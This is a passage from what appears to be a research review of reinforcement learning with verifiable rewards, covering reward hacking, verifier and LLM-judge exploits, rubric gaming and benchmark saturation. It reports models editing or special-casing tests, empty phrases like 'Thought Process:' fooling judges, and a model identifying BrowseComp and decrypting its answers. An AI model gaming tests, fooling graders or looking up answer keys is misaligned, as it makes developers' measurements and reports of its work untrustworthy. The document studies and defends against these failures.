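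*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the main result on Olmo 3, whose developers publish versions from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. This was a course project, but vigji released the code, the documents and every output. The result is evidence against the idea that any RLVR makes a model reward-seeking. It is weaker evidence about o3, which probably went through far more reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 32B also took no shortcuts on the train puzzles, so the Olmo 3 models may just be poor examples of the problem.

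People also disagree about what o3's hacking reveals. In the discussion under *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, one contributor doubts that o3 would seize control of its own reward if it could. They think o3 wants to "solve the task" in certain kinds of programming work, and probably not much beyond that. They add that if the trend continued, it could still make reinforcement learning unsafe for similar reasons. The o3 measurements don't settle this, because the definition of reward-seeking covers both models that value approval for its own sake and models that use it to get something else.

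### Testing the verifier before training

A developer can look for loopholes before a model does. Fuzzing is an old method for finding software bugs in which a program runs on large numbers of strange inputs. Ray adapted it to verifiers by generating wrong answers of many kinds and recording which ones a verifier accepted. Besides the maths and programming checkers, he tested one for tool calls, the structured messages with which a model asks other software to do something, such as send an email. The weakest version checked only that the required fields were present, and it accepted 437 of 500 wrong calls. Each added check closed part of the gap:

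| Check added | Wrong calls accepted, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Required fields are present | 437 |
| The tool's name is correct | 374 |
| The values in the fields are correct | 187 |
| There are no extra fields | 124 |
| No field appears twice | 62 |
| The output contains nothing but the call | 0 |

The weak verifiers were easy to exploit. A simple search over ready-made answers, guided only by the reward, fooled the weak maths checker within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials, and within four in all of them. In a longer search, the average reward from this checker reached 0.97, but a stricter checker accepted only 15 percent of the same answers.

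Ray did not train a language model, and the answers came from a fixed pool. A score of zero also means only that the verifier resists the mistakes someone thought to test. But fuzzing needs no GPUs and can expose an obvious bug before a developer pays for a training run, so there is little reason to skip it.

### Hiding the tests and hardening the environment

Hiding tests works well against cheating that depends on seeing or editing them. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating on their SWE-bench tasks fell to nearly zero, but performance on the original tasks also fell, since tests help with legitimate programming too. Letting models read the tests but not change them restored that performance. Read-only access helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which usually cheated by editing the tests, but it couldn't stop a model from writing code that special-cases particular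 test inputs.

Models cheated less when Zhong and colleagues let them flag a faulty task for a human and end the attempt. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, this lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, with a fairly small loss of performance on the original tasks. It reduced cheating much less for Claude Opus 4.1. The same option might help in training, but only if flagging a broken task earned at least as much reward as cheating on it.

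Hardening the environment means closing the routes a model can use to reach the grader or the answers. Gupta and Joshi report that this cut the exploit rate in Thaman's benchmark from 6.5 to 0.8 percent without lowering the share of tasks that models completed. They also describe an automated procedure by Rajan that repaired 9 of 11 exploitable programming tasks for $3.60 and ran each repair in an isolated container before accepting it. This check matters because the tests that a language model wrote for Rajan often rejected the real fix.

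### Filtering the data and penalising hacks

Countdown-Code suggests a fix at an earlier stage. According to Gupta and Joshi, filtering the imitation examples by the true reward, instead of by tests the model can edit, removes the inherited hacks. This is easy with arithmetic because a separate program can check every answer. In a large software project, the tests may be the best check available, so the developer would have to look for tampering directly, for example by comparing the test files before and after each attempt.

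A developer who can't remove every bad example from the training data may be able to reduce hacking by adding a second reward. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) trained a model on the Countdown-Code task with the usual reward plus a learned one that favours outputs resembling human demonstrations, ten percent of which contained hacks. The model quickly learned to cheat when trained on the usual reward alone, but with both rewards it hacked very little and was nearly as accurate as a model trained on the true reward. The paper doesn't claim that the result holds in other settings, and the method depends on having demonstrations that are mostly free of hacks.

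Another approach is to detect hacks and penalise them during training. Language models that read the transcripts caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheating on *ImpossibleBench*'s LiveCodeBench tasks, but only 42 to 65 percent on its SWE-bench tasks, which are closer to the work that agents do. Wu and Tang found a pattern of activity inside the policy that accompanied shortcuts, and they lowered the advantage of rollouts in which it was strong. In Gupta and Joshi's summary, Phi-4-mini's hacking rate fell from 99.9 to 24.9 percent, and the share of problems it solved rose from 1.2 to 12.0 percent. Suppressing the pattern only after training, as the model wrote its answers, left the hacking rate at 72.3 percent.

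Most of these defences have little evidence from actual training to support them. Gupta and Joshi surveyed 58 studies and found only seven that tested a defence against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. They found no training studies on verifiers for agents, although agents have the most opportunities to tamper.

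## Why do tests with checkable answers stop measuring progress?

A test can rank models only while some of them fail questions that others pass. When nearly every model passes nearly every question, the test is saturated. (A training reward stops being useful in the same way when all the rollouts in a group pass.) Saturation may mean that models have mastered the skill. But scores can also rise because of contamination, when the questions or answers were in the training data, or because developers trained on problems in the test's format. Scores can also stop rising too early if the remaining questions are faulty and correct solutions are marked wrong.

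New questions of the same kind help to distinguish mastery from contamination, since a model that only remembered old answers will do worse on them. Competition mathematics is the clearest case of mastery. It no longer separates the leading models, mainly because they can solve the problems. Two companies' models got perfect scores on the 2026 olympiad problems, which were new. Some older results were inflated, such as those of the Qwen2.5 models, which had probably memorised MATH-500 problems.

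### Why small differences near the top are mostly noise

AIME has 30 questions a year, so each one is worth 3.3 points. Suppose a model has a 95 percent chance of answering each question correctly. The standard deviation of its score is

√(0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 30) = 0.040,

or 4 points, which fits the 3 to 5 points of random variation that Tu and colleagues describe. Chance affects both scores in a comparison, so the difference between two such models has a standard deviation of 4.0 × √2 = 5.6 points. By the usual 95 percent standard, a gap has to exceed 1.96 × 5.6, or about 11 points, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The table repeats the calculation for weaker models.

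| True success rate | Noise in one score | Gap needed between two similar models | Points left to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.1 | 25 | 50 |
| 80% | 7.3 | 20 | 20 |
| 95% | 4.0 | 11 | 5 |

The noise in scores shrinks near the top of the scale, but the room for improvement shrinks faster. When o1 scored 74 percent and GPT-4o scored 12, the gap was far larger than the 9 points of noise, but a model at 95 percent can't be beaten by more than 5 points.

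If two models have true success rates of 95 and 97 percent, a single run of 30 questions will show the better model scoring higher 52 percent of the time, tying 26 percent of the time and scoring lower 22 percent of the time. The test would need about 740 questions for a two-point gap to meet the usual standard of statistical significance, assuming the two models' mistakes are unrelated. Developers often average many attempts at each question instead. This removes most of the luck from the attempts, but the result still depends on which 30 questions the organisers chose.

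METR's time horizon estimates had a similar problem in early 2026. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. To estimate this, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails, and it had few of those left. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released ten weeks earlier, had a horizon of about five hours, so the newer model's horizon could have been barely longer or more than ten times longer.

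Trends across many models are more robust than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete tasks. A consistent error in those times as large as the differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis. METR may also have recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

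### The cleaned test that OpenAI dropped

SWE-bench Verified had both contaminated and faulty questions. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, took its bug reports from 12 open-source projects and hid the tests from the model. Some of these tests rejected correct patches, and some failed because of the Python version. OpenAI therefore had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks, and kept 500. It released these in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) calls a "human-validated subset".

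The set became a standard measure of programming ability, but by February 2026 progress had slowed. The top score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them:

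- In 35.5 percent, the tests were too narrow and required one particular way of writing the fix.
- In 18.8 percent, the tests were too wide and checked for behaviour that the description didn't mention.
- The other 5.1 percent had assorted faults.

In one task with narrow tests, the test file imports a function called get_annotation. The description never mentions that name, so a correct patch that names the function something else fails with an import error. One task with wide tests came from a patch that fixed three bugs in a mathematical function. The description covers only one, but the tests check all three.

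The 59.4 percent applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, which were ones that models tended to fail. It amounts to 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4 percent of the full 500. If nobody could pass those 82 honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6 percent, and the best model had already reached 80.9. The real limit is less exact, because a model can sometimes pass a faulty test by guessing what it requires, and the other 362 tasks may also have faults.

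Models could also pass a faulty task if they had memorized the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter called edit_only, which the task description didn't mention. The model wrote in its reasoning that the software had introduced this parameter around version 4.1, and added the parameter to its solution.

To look for more cases, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models over 15 turns per task, trying different prompts to draw out what they had memorized. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one task from a short piece of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from another fix word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a task's description and fix from the task's identification number. GPT-5 could see the fixes and might have revealed them, so a second model checked the strongest cases for leaks. OpenAI published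 examples but not the number of cases, so it is unclear how much of each model's score came from memory.

The two faults made each other worse. If a test demands a function name that appears nowhere in the task, a model that has memorized the fix will pass, while a model that programs better but has never seen the fix will fail. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same.

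### The replacement had the same trouble

OpenAI instead recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. On the forum page *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, one contributor reported auditing the whole set and finding 15 to 24 percent of the tasks unsolvable. The contributor had told the test's maintainers but got no reply.

OpenAI audited the test too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the top score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision that 200 were broken, or 27.4 percent of the public tasks. Human engineers, five to a task, put the number at 249, or 34.1 percent. In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the task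 description asked for one space but the hidden test expected two. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the test and did not name a replacement.

If every broken task were impossible, no model could score above about 73 percent. Some models have, so they must be passing some of the broken tasks. In 4 to 9 percent of the tasks, the main fault was that the tests checked too little and let incomplete work through. In others, a model may guess the missing requirement or remember it, though OpenAI found much less sign of memorised fixes than in the older test. Because broken tasks can raise a score as well as lower it, we can't correct for them just by lowering the maximum possible score.

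OpenAI attributes the faults to programmers having written the original tests to check one specific change, often after a long discussion with colleagues, and not to define every acceptable solution. OpenAI now favours tests that experienced developers write from scratch to evaluate models. Auditing has also become easier, since agents can inspect thousands of attempts for signs of a faulty question.

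### Practising for the format

Training aimed at a test's format is harder to document because the leading developers rarely publish their training problems. The best public example is probably the *DAPO* model, which was trained only on problems with whole-number answers and improved on AIME but not on Minerva, though nobody has shown that the format caused this difference. The small models whose gains on AIME 2024 mostly did not carry over to AIME 2025 may be another example. Neither case shows that anyone tried to inflate a score.

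Keeping a test private prevents models from memorising its answers, but laboratories can still train them on similar tasks. On Epoch AI's podcast, Burnham speculated that a laboratory might happen to buy a training environment that closely resembles a hidden benchmark. Outsiders would find this very difficult to rule out.

A model with internet access may also find the answers during the test. *大模型的进步，为什么越来越难衡量了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes how this happened when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a set of questions that require difficult web searches. After hundreds of searches in 12 languages had failed on one question, the model began to investigate whether it was taking a benchmark. It identified BrowseComp, found the published code and wrote a program that decrypted the answers to all 1,266 questions. An ordinary check for contaminated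 training data would have missed this.

### Four ways out of an obsolete recipe

Most of these tests combined text-only questions, easily graded answers, and tasks that human experts can do within several hours. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026) calls this recipe obsolete. Its emblematic example is GPQA, which remained useful for an unusually long time but is now clearly saturated. The article proposes giving up at least one of four features.

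- **Text only.** Epoch AI's staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models which step of the instructions first used each part. The top models got about 40 percent right. Informal trials suggested that people could do the task in well under half an hour.
- **Short tasks.** A test could require a model to write a C compiler as good as the ones people use, or to improve over a long series of card games.
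- **Easy grading.** Models could compete for a best-paper award at a conference or submit an article to a law review, where people already judge each other's work. The olympiad's official judges did this for AI solutions in 2025.
- **Tasks that experts can do.** A test can ask for something no human has managed, or for a program that runs faster than the best existing one.

Only one of these four changes means giving up easy grading, so on this argument checkable answers can still measure progress if the tasks become harder in some other way. But harder tasks may soon stop measuring progress too. On GraphWalks, which tests how well a model keeps track of a lot of information at once, the best score was below 40 percent until Claude Mythos reached 80. Adamczewski said that models had saturated many of the early MirrorCode tasks before Epoch AI released the test.

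Optimisation tasks may measure progress for longer because they have no natural top score. AlgoTune, for example, measures how much a model can speed up numerical programs. Even after one model beats the best human result, another can still write a faster program, although the gains may become very small.

### Unsolved problems that a program can check

It may seem impossible to grade an unsolved problem automatically, since nobody has the answer. But a program can sometimes check a solution without having one to compare it with. Euler conjectured in 1769 that four positive fifth powers can never add up to another fifth power. In 1966 Lander and Parkin found that

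27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵,

which anyone can confirm with a few multiplications. A program could have checked a proposed counterexample of this kind at any time before they found it.

FrontierMath: Open Problems is Epoch AI's set of unsolved but checkable problems. The person who contributes a problem also writes its checking program, and Burnham reviews every problem. The hardest part is coming up with a problem, because it must be unsolved, interesting and checkable. Burnham says AI systems are not very good at finding such problems.

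By July 2026, little doubt remained that AI could contribute to research mathematics. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* mentions its work on the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. The remaining question was how important a problem AI could solve, so Epoch AI used mathematicians' opinions to sort its problems into tiers of significance. The proofs of autumn 2026 suggest that AI may eventually solve even problems at the top of such a scale.

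Unsolved problems avoid contamination at first, because training data can't contain solutions that don't exist yet. But each problem works as a test only once, since later models may be trained on the published solution. There may also be too few problems for the percentage solved to mean much, and Epoch AI expects to treat each solution as a case study instead.

### The mathematicians' objection

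On 11 September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to AI companies using mathematical problems as benchmarks. Their letter came a week after AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems (Howlett, 2026, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*). In the letter, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), they accept that models can now solve major problems but argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good measure of progress because it nearly always required new ideas, which other mathematicians then simplified and taught.

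AI can produce the solution without that process. The signatories complain that companies rush to announce results without a proper write-up or credit to earlier work, and leave mathematicians to extract whatever ideas the proofs contain. A program that checks the proof doesn't measure any of this. The later proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, passed every check but had no version in ordinary prose. Huxiu also reports that Tao calls good problems a "non-renewable resource".

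More than 7,000 people had signed the letter within a week, but some mathematicians disagreed with it. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, agrees that there is a crisis and that people learn from problems they fail to solve. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and failed, but the patterns he found in the differences between successive powers later helped him understand polynomials. He objects that some mathematicians, including him, care mainly about solving problems and value understanding as a means to that, and he doesn't want to tell them that their attitude is wrong.

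Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, is more dismissive. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he predicts that the objections "will not age well", because what counts as understanding has changed before, for example with computer-assisted proofs. He may be right about that, but his argument doesn't address the complaint about rushed announcements. A count of solved problems is still a good measure of the ability to solve problems, but the letter gives good reasons not to treat it as a measure of progress in mathematics.

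### Is it worth building more tests?

Harder tests cost a lot more. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* reports that GPQA cost about $100,000, which shocked many academics. Having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour METR tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over $1 million. According to Huxiu, Nick Heiner of the data company Surge AI estimates that a good set of 1,000 coding tasks costs nearly $15 million to make. About a third would need replacing every year, which would cost another $5 million.

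Burnham and Adamczewski think the value of the information benchmarks provide can keep up with their cost. Burnham suggests comparing that cost with AI companies' revenue. He also argues that a test is useful even if models saturate it on the day of its release, because the result makes a vague impression of progress definite. To avoid wasting months of work, he would publish a few hard sample tasks early and see whether models can already do them. He says there is a benchmark to be made as long as someone can spend half a day trying to get a model to do a useful task and still fail.

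If someone had told Adamczewski in 2020 that AI would answer questions like GPQA's, he would have predicted much larger economic effects than had appeared by the time models got half of them right. He suspects that long, messy work is inherently hard to turn into a test. Burnham replies that people expected too much, and that a high GPQA score shows only that a model can answer self-contained science questions of that kind. Both could be right, since a test can accurately measure performance on its own questions and still be a poor guide to performance on other work.

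Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, considers them fundamentally broken but fixable. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning." The article says that poor results on a 1987 speech benchmark helped bring on a long decline in AI funding, and that a neural network's success in 2012 on ImageNet, a test of image recognition, started the deep learning boom. A flawed test can evidently still push a field in a productive direction, which may be why researchers put up with the flaws for so long.

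### Research skills are harder to score

In November 2026, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to its suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results for public models, focusing on skills that matter in AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially. In METR's original plot, the length of task that the leading models could complete doubled every four months.

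Results were weaker where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and that METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress on such tasks is also harder to measure. A program can time a piece of code in seconds, but an expert has to read a proposed evaluation to judge whether it would be useful, and another expert may disagree.

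## Can the method work where there is no answer key?

RLVR needs a program that can distinguish good outputs from bad ones, and nobody has one for most kinds of work. In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner argued in 2025 that progress would depend largely on two questions: where else developers can grade answers to hard problems automatically, and how much training on automatically graded problems improves a model's other work. She thought at least one of the answers had to be favourable for rapid progress to continue.

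A task can have a definite answer and still be hard to grade. Toner's example is whether a particular series of reactions will produce a certain chemical, since checking the answer may require a laboratory experiment. A poem written to specific constraints has no single right answer, but it is fairly easy to check whether it meets them. Researchers have tried several substitutes for the usual checking program, some of which still require a known answer.

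### Judges that compare an answer with a reference

Rule-based checkers often fail when the stored answer is a sentence. A developer can instead give a language model the question, the stored answer and the policy's response, and ask whether the response matches the stored answer. The policy receives a reward of 1 if this judge outputs "yes".

Judges help most when answers are complicated. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026), a team led from Meta trained a 4-billion-parameter model on two sets of problems. Most answers in one set are numbers or simple expressions, while the other set has answers such as matrices and piecewise functions. The table gives the model's average percentage score on a range of maths and science tests.

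| Source of the reward | Trained on simple answers | Trained on complicated answers |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Math-Verify, a rule-based checker | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| General-Verifier, a small model trained as a judge | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, a large general model | 30.5 | 31.8 |

The choice of verifier hardly mattered for simple answers, but for complicated ones the large judge beat the rules by more than 15 points, and the small judge left the model worse than before training. The benefit of using a judge can be much smaller in practice. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open model from the Chinese company StepFun, puts the average advantage of judges over Math-Verify at 2.0 percent on science and maths tasks.

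Judges trained for this job can be too strict. Li, Li and colleagues tested them on *VerifyBench*, a set of roughly 4,000 questions in mathematics and three sciences. The best specialised judge was right 96.5 percent of the time in chemistry, but such judges often rejected correct answers that were worded in unfamiliar ways. General models recognised more of these answers but were more likely to accept wrong ones.

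### "Thought Process:"

The worst failures happen when a policy finds a response that the judge accepts regardless of the question. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered this when one of their training runs collapsed, as they report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They were training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 30,000 questions, with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge, when the policy's responses suddenly shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 other questions, 94.26 percent of the trained model's outputs contained only the words "Thought Process:", and most of the rest were phrases such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90 percent of these outputs correct.

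The team then tried ten empty responses on a range of judges. GPT-4o accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." as the answer to 53.6 percent of GSM8K questions, and Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space for 57.7 percent of MATH problems. Newer models may be harder to fool, but a judge's accuracy on real responses is a poor guide to whether empty ones will fool it. The Qwen judge from the collapsed run agreed with human graders on real responses almost as well as GPT-4o did.

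Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the problem themselves and then compare the stored answer with their own solution instead of the policy's. This would explain why removing the question from the judge's prompt helped. On GSM8K, the Qwen judge accepted an average of 87.6 percent of the empty responses with the question and none without it. On general reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3 to 50.1 percent, and a judge often needs to see such a question to understand the answer.

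General-Verifier, the small judge in the table, accepted a blank space as a correct answer to 66.8 percent of MATH problems. Aggarwal and colleagues attribute its poor results to inaccuracy, but their policy may also have learned to exploit the judge.

Retraining a judge helps against known tricks. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these as wrong and added them to the judge's training data. The new judge accepted almost none of the ten empty responses, but Zhao and colleagues did not train a policy against it. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which Li, Wu and Liu did train policies against a retrained judge. With the original judge, 5 of 10 training runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. Retraining the judge on the tokens that fooled it prevented the collapses, but a new search found other tokens that fooled the retrained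 judge between 8.75 and 31 percent of the time.

A simple filter can catch blank outputs but not every exploit. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that on GSM8K, policies also easily exploited judges without special training, getting them to accept ordinary wrong solutions.

### Rewarding the probability of the reference answer

A developer who has reference answers can also train a model without a judge. In a method called VeriFree, the policy generates its reasoning, and the reward is the probability the policy then assigns to the reference answer.

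Suppose the probability is 0.3. If the policy wrote an answer instead, and a checker paid 1 for an exact match, it would earn

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3

on average. The two rewards therefore have the same average when only one answer counts as correct, but VeriFree's doesn't depend on which answer the policy happens to write.

Long answers cause a difficulty because the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If an answer has 20 tokens and each has a probability of 0.9, the product is only 0.12. A related method, RLPR, uses the average of the token probabilities, which here is 0.9. Gupta and Joshi report that on general questions, RLPR's reward ranks a correct response above a wrong one about 90 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for a judge model and 61 percent for a rule-based checker. (Chance would be 50 percent.)

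These methods tend to give too little credit to reasoning that leads to a correct answer worded differently from the reference, because the reward depends on the reference's exact wording. They also can't help with a question that nobody has answered.

### Scoring an answer against a rubric

If a patient describes chest pain, a doctor could write many different good replies. A rubric lists what a good reply should contain and gives each item a weight. A judge model decides which criteria the reply meets, and the reward is

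weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight.

Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for telling the patient to call an ambulance, 3 for asking about other symptoms and 2 for mentioning risk factors. A reply that does the last two but not the first scores 5 ÷ 10 = 0.5, the same as a reply that only tells the patient to call an ambulance. A rubric can also list things to avoid, and a reply earns the points for those by leaving them out.

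In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the judge's mistakes from faults in the rubric. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. Three stronger models from different companies then checked the verdicts. Every 25 steps, the team measured the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three models rejected.

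That share grew from 39 to 65 percent with the weak judge and stayed between 15 and 21 percent with the strong one. The weak judge often gave credit when a reply met only half of a criterion, or was on the right topic but didn't make the required claim. On HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. Runs on science questions gave similar results.

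They also found a way to detect the peak without the three stronger models. If a policy has learned what the rubrics reward, it should write much the same answer whether or not the rubric is in its prompt. The team therefore had the policy write answers with the rubric and measured how much less probable those answers became without it. In training with the weak judge, this gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the three models' scores. The weak judge's own scores kept rising, so they did not show when to stop training.

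### What a better judge can't repair

The strong judge applied the medical rubrics fairly accurately, but training still seems to have made the answers worse. The three stronger models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of prompts when they compared answers using the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 percent when they compared them without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

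Mahmoud and colleagues think this happens because rubrics tend to reward answers for what they include. About 90 percent of the weight in their rubrics went to including something, and less than 9 percent to avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing every way an answer could mislead someone is much harder than listing the facts a good answer contains. The evidence for this explanation is correlational. The comparison without the rubric also relies on language models, whose preferences may differ from those of doctors.

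*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the drop in quality to adding up points across separate criteria. A policy can miss the most important decision and make up the points with advice that nobody asked for. In one response from a trained model, the instruction to call 911 first appears after 2,165 characters. Grouping the criteria so that they had to be met together, without changing their wording, recovered a third of the lost quality, whereas shortening the answers recovered almost none. The length that Mahmoud and colleagues observed may therefore be mostly a symptom of the problem.

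It also helps if whoever writes a rubric can see a good answer. Gupta and Joshi report a HealthBench score of 35.9 for a model trained on rubrics written with reference answers, and 32.0 for one trained on rubrics written without them. Another approach is to update the rubrics during training. In a conference talk, *New Frontier of AI*, Scale AI says that criteria drawn from comparisons of the model's latest outputs work better than fixed rubrics written by people, and reduce reward hacking. Scale AI, where Mahmoud and colleagues work, sells training data, so it has a commercial interest in this result.

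Policies don't find every flaw in a judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system for planting biases in judges. Gupta and Joshi report that policies learned to exploit six of eight planted biases, after 68 to 478 steps. The policies took longest to find the biases least related to the task. An auditing program that couldn't see the judge flagged all six hacked runs.

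### A strong model as the reward model

Aggarwal and colleagues also trained a policy, a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, without rubrics or reference answers. The policy first wrote 16 solutions to each of a set of problems, and a large model marked them right or wrong. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a 32-billion-parameter judge, which reasoned about each solution before giving a verdict and earned a reward of 1 if its verdict matched the large model's. This judge then supplied the rewards for training the policy on 3,000 problems whose answers rule-based checkers can't handle.

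The table gives the average score on five maths competitions. These have answer keys, so a policy can't raise its score by fooling a judge.

| Reward | Training problems | Reference answers used | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | | | 35.2% |
| Math-Verify | Hard to check | Yes | 35.7% |
| Best conventional reward model | Hard to check | No | 36.1% |
| Math-Verify | Easy to check | Yes | 39.6% |
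| Trained judge | Hard to check | No | 43.4% |

The policy trained without reference answers did better than the one trained with both reference answers and easily checked problems. But the method may be hard to apply to the strongest models, because it worked best when the judge was much more capable than the policy. An untrained 1.7-billion-parameter judge, the same size as the policy, raised the score to 38.8 percent, and training that judge on the policy's solutions didn't improve the result.

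The judge also had to learn from solutions written by the policy it would grade. When the 32-billion-parameter judge learned from other models' solutions, the policy reached at most 41.1 percent, slightly less than the 41.9 percent it reached with an untrained judge of the same size. A developer may therefore have to retrain the judge as the policy changes.

The method seemed to work for general requests too. When an untrained copy of the policy served as the judge during training, the policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 37.5 to 43.9 percent. This result is less certain because GPT-4o decided the winners. Gupta and Joshi describe other experiments in which policies trained by reasoning judges also learned to fool the stronger judge used to evaluate them, with a win rate of 89.6 percent on a creative writing test.

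### Letting the model's own answers vote

A model can also supply its own answer key. In *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, the model answers each question many times, a program takes the most common answer as the label, and each attempt that matches it earns a reward. Gupta and Joshi report that this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 from 12.9 to 40.2 percent. The model trained on the test questions, though without their answers, and may also have seen them in pretraining, so the gain is a poor guide to how well the method would work on new questions.

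At the start of training, only 37 percent of the labels were correct, but 92 percent of the rewards were. To see how, suppose a model makes 64 attempts at a problem. Six give the same wrong answer, two give the right answer, and 56 give various other wrong answers. The label is wrong, but the program correctly gives those 56 attempts no reward, so 87.5 percent of the rewards are right. That figure is misleading because the six rewarded attempts are all wrong and the two right ones get no reward. On this problem J is about −0.1, so training makes the right answer less likely.

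*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two causes of wrong labels. With few attempts, an unusual answer can win the vote by chance, and more attempts will usually correct this. But if the model's most common answer is wrong, more attempts make that answer more likely to win. Training can then reinforce the error by rewarding the wrong answer, which gets a larger share of the votes in the next round, as *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates. In that study, the majority was wrong on about a quarter of MATH-500 problems and nearly three quarters of AIME 2024 problems.

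*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found that self-generated rewards help at first but later cause training to collapse, although small training sets can prevent this. Gupta and Joshi report that every self-generated reward in the study led to collapse by roughly 1,000 steps in large-scale training. In one run with majority votes, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80 to 48 percent within about 260 steps, while the reward itself kept rising.

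Average scores can hide some of the damage. In another study, which pooled results from three models, training with majority votes made 21.6 percent of problems unsolvable for the models and only 0.7 percent newly solvable. Accuracy on a single attempt still stayed the same or rose, because the models became more consistent on problems they could already solve.

### A little outside checking

Small amounts of reliable information can prevent much of this damage. Gupta and Joshi describe three ways to add it:

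- A system called JURY-RL tries to prove the majority answer in Lean before using it as the label. For one model, the average over nine tests was 35.40 with this check and 35.56 with true answers.
- Another team bought correct labels for 20 percent of the problems. This prevented collapse when the team chose the problems carefully, but not when it chose them at random.
- *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* gives extra votes to answers that pass a check with software tools. Only 25 to 39 percent of the answers that passed were right, but the extra votes still improved on plain majority voting for all 15 combinations of model and test. Discarding every answer that failed the check made results worse.

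These results are encouraging, but they come from areas where reliable checks already exist. Lean can't check whether a legal argument is persuasive. For questions like that, the outside information would have to come from experts, and the 20 percent experiment suggests that the choice of cases they review matters a good deal.

### How far training on maths and code carries over

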